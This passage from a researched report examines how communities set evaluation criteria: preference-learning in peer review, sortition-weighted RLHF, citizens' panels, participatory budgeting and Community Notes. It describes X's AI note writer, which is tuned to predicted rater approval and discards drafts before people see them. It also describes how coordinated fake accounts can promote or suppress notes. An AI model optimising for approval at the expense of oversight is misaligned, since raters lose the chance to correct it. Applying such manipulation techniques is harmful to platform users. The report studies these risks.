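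They then compared the actual rating in each review with the rating the shared function implied from that reviewer's criterion scores. The median gap was 0.8 points on a 0–10 scale, and 1% of reviews were more than 3 points off. The estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change comes from accepting the 29% of papers with the highest average rating, first using the actual ratings and then the implied ones. Because scores cluster around the cutoff, small changes in ratings can change many decisions. In the same model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level (2 points) would reverse about 30% of decisions.

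The 16% probably overstates the effect of different weights, because replacing the ratings also removes everything that the three criterion scores do not capture. A reviewer may have noticed an ethical problem, or thought that a paper rated 3 for soundness was nearly a 4. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that reviewers can have valid reasons to depart from the shared function. The 16% could also understate the effect if some reviewers chose a verdict first and adjusted their criterion scores to justify it, which would hide real differences in weights.

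Whether to remove differences in how judges weigh the criteria depends partly on how projects are assigned to judges. At a conference, each paper goes to only a few reviewers, and its authors can fairly complain if it is rejected because its three reviewers care unusually little about novelty. In Winterthur, every member can support any project, so no applicant depends on which members are assigned. The differences between members then reflect the diversity that the lottery was meant to bring in, and replacing their scores with those of a shared function would defeat the purpose of the lottery.

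If a conference's theorists want proofs and its applied researchers want experiments, a single function that averages their views may undervalue the best work of both. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate functions for such groups, but leave open how to compute them efficiently. Their method can also be used more cautiously, to flag unusual reviews without changing their scores. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used it this way, according to *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022). Someone can then ask the reviewer for a reason, and a good one may reveal a criterion missing from the review form.

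The same comparison can be used to audit an AI evaluator. Using papers from ICLR 2024, Kitch and Shah fitted separate functions to reviews by people and by two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70b. GPT-4o's function typically differed from the human one by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, and Llama's by about 2.3. GPT-4o was also much more consistent than the human reviewers. But a single evaluator applies any mistaken weight to every project, whereas the quirks of many reviewers partly cancel out.

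### Median or mean

Fitting one function to many people's judgments requires a rule for adding up the errors, and the rule determines whose judgments count. Noothigattu and colleagues study a family of rules with two settings, p and q:

loss = { sum over reviewers of [ sum over papers of |rating − f|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

A higher p puts more weight on avoiding a large error on any one of a reviewer's papers, while a higher q puts more weight on avoiding a result that is far from any one reviewer.

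There is no correct answer to test the settings against, so they are judged by whether they satisfy three principles. If all reviewers give a paper the same rating, the result should match it. If one paper's ratings, sorted from high to low, are at least as good as another's at every position, its result shouldn't be lower. And no reviewer should be able to pull the result closer to their real opinion by misreporting that opinion.

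Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail badly. With p = 2 and q = 1, a paper rated 2, 0 and 0 can score lower (0.25) than one rated 1, 0 and 0 (0.30). With squared errors (p = q = 2), reviewers can gain by exaggerating. If one reviewer honestly gives a paper 1 and another gives it 0, the result is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by claiming 2.

When every reviewer rates every paper and they all agree on the criterion scores, setting p = q = 1 amounts to taking the median rating. A reviewer whose rating is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating. But Barceló and colleagues point out that the median gives a paper rated 8, 8, 3 and 8 the same result as one rated 8, 8, 9 and 8. They prove that no method whose results change smoothly with the ratings can respect unanimity, always reward strictly better ratings, and prevent reviewers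 from gaining by misreporting.

They also show that the protection fails when reviewers disagree about the criterion scores, as real reviewers do. A tiny misreport can then change the result a lot, so the case for p = q = 1 is much weaker in practice than in theory.

The choice between the median and the mean also affects how much a minority's views count. If seven judges give a project 3 and three give it 9, the median is 3 and the mean is 4.8. The median would be the same if the three enthusiasts had given it a 4, while the mean reflects how strongly they feel but gives them a reason to exaggerate. Kitch and Shah use squared errors, which correspond to the mean. This suits their aim of describing preferences accurately but makes the method riskier where judges know that their scores will shape the rule.

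Noothigattu and colleagues applied their version to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. It selected 79.2% of the papers that the conference had accepted, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been rejected. The researchers believe the new list is better because it reflects the opinion of the whole community. But the overlap measures only how much the method changes the list, so it can't be used to tell whether the new list is better.

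### A model for each stakeholder

Learning a separate function for each person avoids merging their priorities too early. Conference reviewers usually judge too few papers for this, but a community can ask its members extra questions. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reported an early attempt with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier neighbourhoods meant longer drives for volunteers.

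Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations took part. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other factors. The researchers used the answers to fit a weighted sum of these factors for each person. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then answer more questions to retrain the learned model.

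Fifteen people later compared the two models without knowing which was which, and ten chose the learned one. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. For many participants, the learned model was also newer, so it may have done better partly because their views had changed.

One participant preferred their handwritten rule to the learned model, even though the rule matched only 76% of their answers and the model matched 90%. They thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust case-by-case answers. Another noticed that they had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided size shouldn't count. A model that reproduces people's past choices will also reproduce such inconsistencies, which is a good reason to let people correct it.

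For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients. With m recipients, the one ranked first got m − 1 points, the second got m − 2, and so on down to zero. Adding up the points across models gave the final order. A dispatcher saw the top twelve with an explanation and made the final choice. In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, and deliveries were no less efficient.

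Participants also decided how much each group's models should count. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The study included only three staff members, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. The people who ate the food, who were the largest part of the affected community by this report's definition, had no votes. Lee and colleagues left them out because they rarely knew how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers relied on the recipient organisations' staff to speak for them.

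### Accurate votes, distorted agreement

In a large online consultation, most people vote on only a few of the proposals, and organisers may use a model to predict their other votes. A model can get most individual votes right and still misstate what the community agrees on. Suppose each of 100 people has a 60% chance of supporting a project. The best guess for each person is "yes", so a model that fills in everyone's most likely vote will be right about 60 times, but its predictions will show unanimous support. Averaging the probabilities would give the correct 60%.

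In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested how common such distortions are. They released data from four consultations, with nearly 90,000 participants, about a million votes and 22 languages, and added ten older consultations. In their illustration, a model infers 75% of the hidden votes correctly, but one proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40% because the errors are concentrated on that proposal.

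They compared several methods, from simple matching of people with similar voting histories to neural networks and a language model. Accuracy poorly predicted whether a method preserved the overall pattern. It explained only 5% of the variation in how often the completed approval rates were statistically plausible given the real votes, and 13% of the variation in how badly the methods distorted support within political groups. The most accurate method overall ranked fifth on plausibility and sixth on distortion within groups.

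To measure that distortion, Lequeu and colleagues find the group whose approval the model gets most wrong for each proposal. They then average these errors across proposals. Even the best method had an average error of 21.7 percentage points. This figure may be too high, because two of the three consultations with information about people's backgrounds had only about six votes per proposal, and so very few from any one group. But no method reached 95% in any consultation on the plausibility measure, which doesn't depend on those groups. Giving the models more votes per person improved accuracy but barely changed plausibility, so more data alone may not solve the problem.

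Checking that a model is equally accurate for every group isn't enough either. Suppose tenants support a rent office and oppose a car park, while homeowners want the opposite. A model that predicts 50% support for both projects in both groups can be equally accurate for each group, but the disagreement between them would be missing from its predictions and from any bridging score calculated from them. A fund that fills in missing votes should therefore publish each project's real votes by group next to the totals that include predicted votes, and collect more votes where the two differ.

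### Whose judgments the model learns from

Even a perfect model of past judgments reflects the make-up of the group that made them. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but the volunteer and paid raters who make these choices are rarely a cross-section of the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow a remedy from citizens' assemblies in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

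Their first scheme, Hard Panel, draws a panel from the raters using demographic quotas and trains only on the panel's choices. Their second, Soft Panel, keeps every rater but weights each one by their chance of being drawn. In the earlier example, where the panel was split evenly between graduates and non-graduates, volunteers with a degree had a 29% chance of a seat and those without had a 67% chance. Soft Panel would count each non-graduate about 2.3 times as much as each graduate, giving the two groups equal total influence. Both schemes also stop people who made many comparisons from counting for more than people who made few.

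Sana and colleagues started with 1,394 raters and drew a panel of 145 to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained versions of a language model on each set of choices and had each version answer 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. A stronger AI model then ranked the answers. Hard Panel, which used about a tenth of the comparisons, beat the version trained on the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time, and Soft Panel beat it 52.0% of the time.

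The gap between the two schemes is puzzling because Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so both have the same target representation. Hard Panel's larger lead may come partly from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training repeatedly on a smaller set, though the ranking held when the researchers shortened Hard Panel's training. Drawing several panels would show how much of the lead is due to luck. Until then, the 52.0% is the safer estimate of what representativeness adds, and some of that may come from giving each rater an equal voice.

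The test also relied on an AI judge, and only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The others matched American quotas, but a British churchgoer and an American one may want different things. Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Weighting also cannot help anyone missing from the pool. No weight could have represented the views of the people who ate 412 Food Rescue's donations, because none of them had answered the questions.

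### An AI writer trained on ratings

X now uses learned approval to decide what to show its raters. Since September 2025, Community Notes has let AI systems propose notes, which X displays only if people's ratings produce a high enough consensus score. The largest of these systems is the Community Writer, built by the notes team at X's parent company, SpaceXAI. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters approved for display, while using only 22% of all ratings.

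Predictions of approval guide almost every step:

1. A model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a successful note, using their content, their author's history and how users have reacted.
2. Two language models research the post and draft notes. SpaceXAI trained one of them on what contributors had found helpful in the past.
3. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. One compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures.
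4. After publication, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The platform's rules push all AI writers in this direction. A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500.

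Contributors benefit because more of their ratings go to notes that X eventually shows. The share was 29% for the Community Writer's notes, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers. The number of notes by people and AI shown each day rose by 86% after AI writers arrived. People remain important as authors, since 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI proposal. Another 42% had no human proposal, which Miller and colleagues read as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. The Community Writer's speed may be part of the reason. Where it and someone else both proposed notes, its surviving note came first 60% of the time.

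The drawback is harder to see, because raters can't approve a note that a filter has discarded. The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts with successful human notes, but only 55.8% remained after the first model's selection. The model therefore screened out about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people had written a note that others found helpful. Early deletion also gives the first few raters unusual power, because a note they rate badly loses the chance to win over later raters. If SpaceXAI trains future models on the resulting ratings, they will learn mostly from notes that earlier models predicted would succeed. Raters still decide which of the remaining notes are helpful, but they have less and less opportunity to show that their taste has changed or that the model predicted it wrongly.

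Grant applicants could use a learned preference function in the same way, scoring each draft with it and submitting the one with the highest predicted score. Approval of a note depends partly on facts that raters can check, but an applicant can often raise a project's predicted approval by describing it differently, without changing the project itself. As more applicants did this, applications would grow more alike and high scores would become a less reliable sign of a good project. A fund could watch for this by sending its judges a small random sample of the applications the model would have rejected, without identifying them as such, and counting how many the judges chose to fund.

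## What makes community-set criteria legitimate

The fact that a rating, vote, panel or learned model produced a criterion is not by itself a reason to follow it. Philosophers usually call a standard legitimate if people ought to follow it, while social scientists more often mean that people accept it. Residents may accept a rule they have never examined, or reject a fair one because they lost, so a standard can meet one definition without meeting the other. The Winterthur committee's satisfaction with its own process is evidence only that the people who held the power accepted it.

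The main argument that evaluators ought to follow a community's criteria has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People whose lives a set of projects may change have a claim to shape the standard for judging those projects.
2. A particular procedure, such as a vote or a citizens' panel, gives them a fair and effective say.
3. The standard that comes out of the procedure therefore has authority over the evaluator.

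### Who counts as affected

People's claim to help set the criteria rests on the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz (2015), who criticises the principle in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, formulates it as the view that competent adults should have an equal right to take part in a decision if, and only if, it is likely to affect their interests significantly. A city's boundary is often a fair guide to who is affected, but a poor one when a decision's effects reach beyond it. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that living nearby matters only because neighbours tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty.

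Suppose a town's fund can pay either to raise the embankments along the river or to turn farmland upstream back into flood meadow. The embankments would keep the town dry but send more flood water to a village downstream. The meadow would slow the water for everyone but take the farmers' fields. Whether the villagers or the farmers are harmed depends on the choice, so nobody can tell who has a right to take part until the decision has been made. This is the boundary problem as Goodin posed it in 2007.

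An obvious fix is to include everyone whom any option might harm, which brings in both the farmers and the villagers. But the fund could also spend its money on a school, or on a clinic in another country, so almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this and concludes, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, that almost everybody on earth should in principle be able to vote on almost any decision anywhere. Goodin treats this as an ideal to approximate. Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, and an ideal without boundaries can't help them.

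The problem is worse for criteria than for single projects. Winterthur's committee wrote its impact fields before any applications arrived, so nobody could have listed the people the projects would affect. A town that gives a 40% weight to "homes protected within the town" disadvantages the village before anyone proposes an embankment.

Including too many people can also cause harm. Goodin argues that voters with nothing at stake will vote more or less at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people also vote from prejudice, trivial interests or mistaken ones. In Lagerspetz's example, a decision affects 1,000 people, but a million others can also vote on it. If the million split 50.1% to 49.9%, their margin of 2,000 votes is enough to defeat the 1,000, even if the 1,000 vote unanimously.

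Lagerspetz also asks why the right should be equal if it rests on interests, since a villager who could lose a house has more at stake than a townsperson who could lose a footpath. Many people seem to share this intuition. *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two British experiments in which climate assemblies that recruited from particularly affected groups won more support than purely random ones, though theories of procedural fairness had suggested the opposite. The researchers surveyed around 3,000 people, and the targeted assemblies reserved half their seats for groups such as young people and energy workers, according to Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies*.

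If the embankments last for 80 years, many of the people who will live behind them are not yet born and can't take part. Lagerspetz concludes that the principle doesn't cover them, because they can neither vote nor authorise anyone to speak for them. Appointing a spokesperson may improve the decision, but it isn't participation. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, treats future generations as a separate boundary problem and mentions proxies as a possibility. Either way, a town can't justify its criteria to future residents by claiming that they took part, so it has to show that the criteria treat them fairly.

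These objections don't defeat the weaker claim that people who are likely to be seriously affected by a type of project should have a say in how the evaluator judges it, wherever they live. That would give the downstream village seats on the town's panel, but it wouldn't determine how many.

### Who gets a say in practice

In each of Winterthur's four rounds, between 6% and 15% of the invited residents joined the committee. People with little free time or confidence are less able to take up an invitation. In Lisbon, where the organisers neither reserved seats nor balanced the draw by social group, *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that assembly members were more educated and more often in white-collar jobs, much like elected politicians.

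People see a decision process as less fair when they learn that its panel doesn't mirror the population. In a 2022 experiment, 1,308 Irish residents read about a fictitious decision that went against their views. Those who read that a panel closely mirroring the population had advised parliament rated the process about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) fairer than those who read that parliament had decided alone. The gain was roughly half as large when the panel's share of graduates was 5 percentage points too high. It disappeared when the share of people who had started on the opposing side was 20 points too high. In Winterthur's 2025 committee, the share of members with tertiary education was about 16 points too high.

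Votes are open to more people, but most of them don't take part. In Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people voted by Pournaras's count, or 12%. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) puts the figure at about 1,800 of 22,000 residents, or 8%. The voting rule can reduce the effect of low turnout on which projects win. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), Fairstein, Benadè and Gal had 1,800 people vote in four experimental elections. The winners under the Method of Equal Shares stayed much the same even when most of the population didn't vote, while the winners under the greedy rule depended heavily on how many people did.

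That stability can fail when one group stays away more than another. In the earlier example of a town with 100 voters, Equal Shares funded a library for the south and a road for the north. If 25 of the library's 38 supporters don't vote, the other 13 can't afford it. The add-one rule then raises everyone's virtual share until the northern hall becomes affordable, and the north receives the whole 100,000.

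Members also need a say in something that matters. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review by a British research centre, notes that organisers can influence an assembly through the question, the format and their response to its recommendations. A panel asked how high the embankments should be isn't invited to propose a meadow instead. Winterthur's members wrote their own criteria, but the foundation had already reserved the money for culture and capped the size of requests. Some framing is unavoidable, but members can correct part of it if they are allowed to add questions and call their own witnesses.

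### Must everyone else defer to a panel?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving even a well-designed panel authority over other citizens. Its members may resemble the public when they arrive, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds, and the more it does, the less their conclusions match what everyone else thinks. A resident who disagrees with the panel has to assume that they would have changed their mind too. Yet some members usually hear all the evidence and still end up in the minority, so the resident can't know which side they would have joined. The resident also didn't choose the members and can't remove them. Lafont calls obedience on these terms blind deference, and would use panels to inform and provoke public debate while leaving the decision to the public and its elected institutions.

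The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who favours giving panels real power, replies that all representation involves deference. Few voters could explain the budget their parliament has just passed. A lottery also gives people an equal chance of holding power, which elections do not. Landemore thinks legitimacy also requires authorisation by a majority, and she wants outsiders to be able to follow a panel's work, contribute to it and challenge the result. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, also political theorists, add that trust need not be blind, because a busy person can reasonably rely on a panel of people like themselves with no career to protect, and save their attention for the issues they care about most.

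These replies show that panels aren't alone in requiring deference. They don't fully answer the complaint about control, because voters can't punish a dissolved panel the way they can punish a government at the next election. A fund that convenes a new panel every year partly makes up for this, since the next panel can change the criteria.

Trust is also a poor guide to quality if people don't respond to the features that make a panel trustworthy. In American survey experiments, Már and Gastil (2021) found that telling voters about a panel's design did not make them see it as more legitimate. One result suggested that learning about balanced partisan testimony lowered trust. The panels' findings improved voters' knowledge and swayed their opinions, largely regardless of how much voters trusted the panel. This fits the role Lafont prefers for panels, which is to inform voters, who then make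 the decision.

The legitimacy of community-set criteria depends largely on who has to obey them. Lafont's objection concerns authority over fellow citizens, whereas the argument from affectedness supports authority over an evaluator. A private foundation can commit itself to applying a panel's criteria, which gives its staff a reason to comply even if no resident has any obligation to the panel. A city that makes the same commitment when spending taxes must also justify the criteria to the residents who pay for the projects and live with them.

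### When a criterion counts as accepted

Even a panel with authority needs a rule for deciding which criteria its members have accepted. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose three grounds for rejecting an option: too few people consent to it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a decisively better option is available. People state which options they find acceptable and how they rank them. Any number of options can pass, including none.

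The test for sufficient support is a threshold, such as approval by half the voters. A threshold can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from those of a united group that finds an option intolerable, so Dong and colleagues add a veto. A group can block an option if none of its members approves of it and

size of the group / number of people who approve > 1 − share of all options that every member ranks above it

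Suppose 100 people consider five criteria for river projects, and 82 approve of "homes protected within the town". The other 18 live downstream, and all reject it and rank it last. Because they prefer four of the five options, or 80%, they can block it if their objections exceed 20% of the approvals. Their 18 objections are 22% of the 82 approvals, so the criterion fails despite its large majority.

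Dividing a group's size by the number of approvals makes widely liked options harder to block. Dividing by all 100 voters would be simpler and proportional, but the villagers would then have only 18% and would lose. It can also let through options that hardly anybody approves of. Doubling everyone's veto would keep those options out, but a group of 10 could then block up to 20% of the options. Under the approval-weighted rule, the same group can be sure of blocking only about 11% (10/90), and a majority can still block anything it rejects.

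The test for better options compares them in pairs. A voter favours one option over another if they approve of it but not the other, or if they reject both but prefer it. The rule keeps the options that can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If any options have unanimous approval, the rule keeps only those.

This last test is better suited to choosing between rival versions of one criterion than to choosing a whole list. If everybody approves of "benefits the community" and 95% approve of "gives priority to the poorest districts", the rule keeps only the first, which barely distinguishes between projects. The veto also depends on how the organisers write the list. If they include two almost identical versions of the criterion that the villagers dislike, the villagers prefer only four of the six options to either version. They would then need more than 33% to block either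 one, so their 22% is no longer enough.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, including judgments about AI answers to ethical questions and about priorities for donated kidneys. In 50 of 319 AI cases and 37 of 60 kidney cases, a simple majority threshold admitted options that the proportional veto would have blocked. The proportional veto alone admitted options without majority support in all 60 kidney cases. The approval-weighted veto avoided both failures in every case, as is mathematically guaranteed. The tests therefore show how often the simpler rules fail, but not whether people would regard the results as legitimate. The analysis assumes that people report their views honestly.

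A community that agrees on criteria must still decide how to weight them. The theory allows it to treat every possible set of weights as an option, but Dong and colleagues leave open how to calculate all the acceptable sets when there are infinitely many.

### What people outside the process accept

Most evidence on public acceptance comes from experiments in which people read about a fictitious decision. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether they supported a universal basic income, then told each of them that the decision had gone against their view. The researchers varied whether a citizens' panel had advised on the decision, whether the decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10.

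| | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Panel whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel whose advice was overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Compared with having no panel, a panel whose advice prevailed raised fairness by 37% of a standard deviation and acceptance by 22%. The referendum had a larger effect than either kind of panel, perhaps because everyone could vote in it. The gains from panels were mainly among people with little trust in politicians. The comparison between the two kinds of panel is imperfect, because participants whose panel lost had also read that the panel agreed with them.

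Ignoring a panel did no measurable harm in that experiment, but it did in a Belgian study in which 3,102 people read about how the Flemish government spent €10 million on transport. Perceived fairness was 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when the government followed a panel's advice than when it decided without a panel, and 0.64 points lower when it ignored the advice. Ignoring the advice also lowered willingness to accept the decision by 0.53. Support seemed somewhat lower when the government adopted only one of the panel's two proposals than when there was no panel. A city may therefore do better not to ask a panel for criteria it isn't prepared to use.

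Panels aren't uniquely able to win public confidence either. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared six sources of advice across 42 policy issues in an experiment with 2,376 people. Advice from citizens' assemblies made parliamentary decisions seem more legitimate than no advice did, but experts and written consultations had a larger effect. Advice most improved the perceptions of people who disliked the outcome, but it didn't make them more willing to accept that outcome. It didn't increase the perceived legitimacy of referendums, which was already higher.

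The evidence on voting rules is weaker. Support for Equal Shares in Aarau rose between two surveys, but only people who had voted took the second. The city had explained the method on its website beforehand, and afterwards it published how much money each district received, so people were reacting to the explanation as well as the rule. The surveys can't show whether the large majority who didn't vote would accept the result.

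Explanations seem to matter. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants who could neither express their views nor see how others had voted described the process as hollow. Across the study, participants' willingness to abide by a decision depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. They wanted to see the tallies and read why a proposal had passed or failed. A fund could provide both at little cost. However, these findings are participants' own accounts and don't measure how much difference providing them would make.

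### Ireland and France

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that followed from the work of a Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality. About 68% voted against extending the constitution's definition of the family beyond marriage, and about 74% voted against replacing its passage on women's duties in the home with a clause on care. Six years earlier, voters had approved the change on abortion that a different assembly recommended. An assembly's support does not guarantee the public's support.

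But people voted on the government's wording, not the assembly's. The assembly had wanted the state to be obliged to take reasonable measures to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some people who agreed with the assembly therefore had reason to vote no, and we can't tell from the result how many did. Communities face the same risk whenever officials turn a panel's criteria into a scoring form. Asking the panel to approve the final wording would reduce that risk.

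In France, the problem arose before any public vote. The Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members drawn by lot, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". According to figures cited by Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53% of the proposals and weakened or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about 10% intact. Elected politicians may have good reasons to reject a panel's advice, and Lafont's argument supports leaving them free to do so. But Macron's promise gave the members a claim to have it kept, whether or not they had any authority over the French public. A government that wants to keep its discretion should say so at the start, then explain each departure from the advice.

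### Criteria set by experts

Experts can claim authority on different grounds, because they know things that the affected community may not. A hydrologist can predict that an embankment will flood the village downstream, while a panel of townspeople might never think of the village. Expert criteria can therefore protect absent people better than a vote among those present. The public often values this knowledge. In British citizens' juries on trade policy, Robinson found that members trusted experts more than anyone else involved. They wanted the government to consult them and act on sound advice, but few wanted to decide themselves.

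Deciding how much flooding in the village is acceptable to keep the town centre dry requires a value judgment as well as knowledge of rivers. A common solution is for experts to estimate each project's effects and for the community to decide how much each effect should count. The choice of measure also involves values, so residents need a chance to question it. For example, if the experts count damage in money, one expensive villa may outweigh several caravans.

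Any comparison should also use realistic versions of both expert committees and citizens' panels. Experts may share a profession's blind spots or depend on the funder that appointed them, and the reviewers of research grants described earlier often disagreed. Citizens' panels can be unrepresentative, badly briefed or ignored. An expert committee that publishes its draft criteria and has to answer villagers' objections gives them more of a say than a citizens' panel on which they have no seats.

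## How the criteria can be captured

A panel of townspeople may overlook the village downstream because nobody thought of it, or because someone made sure nobody mentioned it. Only the second is capture, which requires both controlling the process and using that control against the rest of the community. An organiser who controls a panel's agenda but uses that control fairly has not captured the panel, and neither has a majority that votes carelessly without controlling the process.

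### When a campaign becomes capture

Suppose a school needs new toilets. Parents write a proposal, hand out leaflets at the gate and bring 400 people to vote. The toilets win funding over a park path that more residents would have used, though the parents did only what anyone else was free to do.

Schools often do well in such votes. New York City Council (2026) lists 80 winning projects from that spring's participatory budgeting, in which nearly 130,000 people voted. Public schools account for 41 of the projects and about $15.2 million of the $24.6 million. Anyone aged 11 or over can vote, which gives schools many potential supporters, but their needs may still be real. Chalkbeat's *Haven't heard of participatory budgeting?* (2018) describes a Brooklyn parent who proposed new school technology after seeing a boy lose his class project when an old laptop failed. High turnout doesn't guarantee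 a win either. West Side Rag (2017) reports that one Manhattan high school lost even though its entire student body had voted, then won the following year.

In 2013, some schools in the Polish city of Płock had ballot boxes on their premises, and one was reportedly going to reward pupils with conduct points if their parents returned completed ballots (Pięta, 2022, *Udział placówek oświatowych w budżetach obywatelskich*, "The participation of educational institutions in civic budgets"). That school would have used its authority over children to obtain votes, which a group of park users could not do. A reasonable test for capture is whether the losing side could have used the same means, and whether it has a fair chance of winning next time or changing the rules.

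The test is harder to apply when a group's advantage is built in. Schools can easily reach their pupils, parents and staff. In the 2019/2020 round in Łódź, another Polish city, school projects won almost 40% of the money. Residents objected that the city was already obliged to maintain its schools. If the participatory budget pays for a gym repair the city would otherwise have funded, the city's general budget saves that money, and the parents have campaigned for something they were already owed.

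Łódź responded by making school projects compete in the citywide pool, where they couldn't crowd out small neighbourhood projects. Fewer than 20 school projects won in the next round, down from 73. Parents might call this capture too, since officials changed who competed with whom and an organised group lost. The Method of Equal Shares would have been a less selective remedy because it limits every group to its own share of the budget.

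### Four points of control

Someone who wants to capture a process can do so at four points:

- Entry determines who takes part.
- The agenda determines which projects, criteria and questions they can consider.
- Weighting determines how much each criterion, and each person's judgment, counts.
- Delivery determines what officials do with the result.

Someone who controls one point can have no need to control the others. In Kraków, 494 district projects but only 99 citywide ones reached the ballot in one round, according to Radio Kraków's *Budżet Obywatelski Województwa Małopolskiego*. Natalia Nazim, a resident who had submitted proposals for years, complained that the city gave no reasons for many of its rejections. The rejections may all have been sound, but if the city doesn't give reasons, residents can't tell a sensible check from a politically motivated one.

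Delivery is easy to neglect because attention fades after the vote. In 2010, residents of Chicago's 49th ward began allocating their alderman's yearly public works budget of about $1.3 million. Stewart, Miller and colleagues compared the sums voted with the sums spent in *Participatory Budgeting in the United States* (2014). Residents allocated $102,000 to street resurfacing for 2010, but spending on roads came to $216,873. Sidewalks received $166,349 instead of $188,292, and the city didn't install the artistic bike racks that year. Stewart and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to complications in the city's budgeting. An alderman who favoured roads could produce similar figures, so any city that runs such a vote should publish both what residents allocated and what it spent.

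### Faking agreement

Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, which they control. One group can therefore run accounts that appear to disagree with each other, then have them all support the same note.

In July 2026, Selvam and colleagues reported how vulnerable the core scoring formula is to this. They took real ratings from X and simulated how many more a note would need to reach the threshold for display. If the added accounts could have any viewpoint found among real raters, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have reached the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range of viewpoints that the team's simulated accounts achieved. Fewer than ten extra ratings were never enough to promote a note that had started in the "not helpful" range, so the weakness mainly concerns mediocre notes.

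The team also showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which is a fault in the formula. They estimated that promoting one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it to maintain ten accounts with verified phone numbers.

These figures don't account for X's other safeguards. The platform looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. Displayed notes also attract new ratings, which may cause them to be taken off display. But the simulation used a simple search, so a more sophisticated attacker might need fewer ratings. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so their assessment of its defences isn't independent.

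X has added a defence that relies on attackers needing to choose which notes to rate. It asks some contributors, through notifications and a special feed, to rate particular notes. It then calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone, and keeps a note hidden if the two scores differ too much. An attacker would need enough accounts for X to happen to ask several of them about the right note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the attack would require 100 times as many accounts and cost about $3,000. That would deter a prankster, but not a company or government with a lot at stake in one post.

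Most of the alternatives would make the system less open or slower. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Withholding them would make attacks harder to plan, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding faults like this one. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest contributors, and a higher threshold would delay notes or keep more of them hidden. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, compared with less than 10% for notes attached after about 48 hours.

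### Suppressing good notes

The check on solicited ratings can hide a note that attackers have promoted, but it doesn't restore one they have voted down. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated people. When 5–20% of these raters deliberately marked down good notes that had a particular slant, they could keep those notes from appearing.

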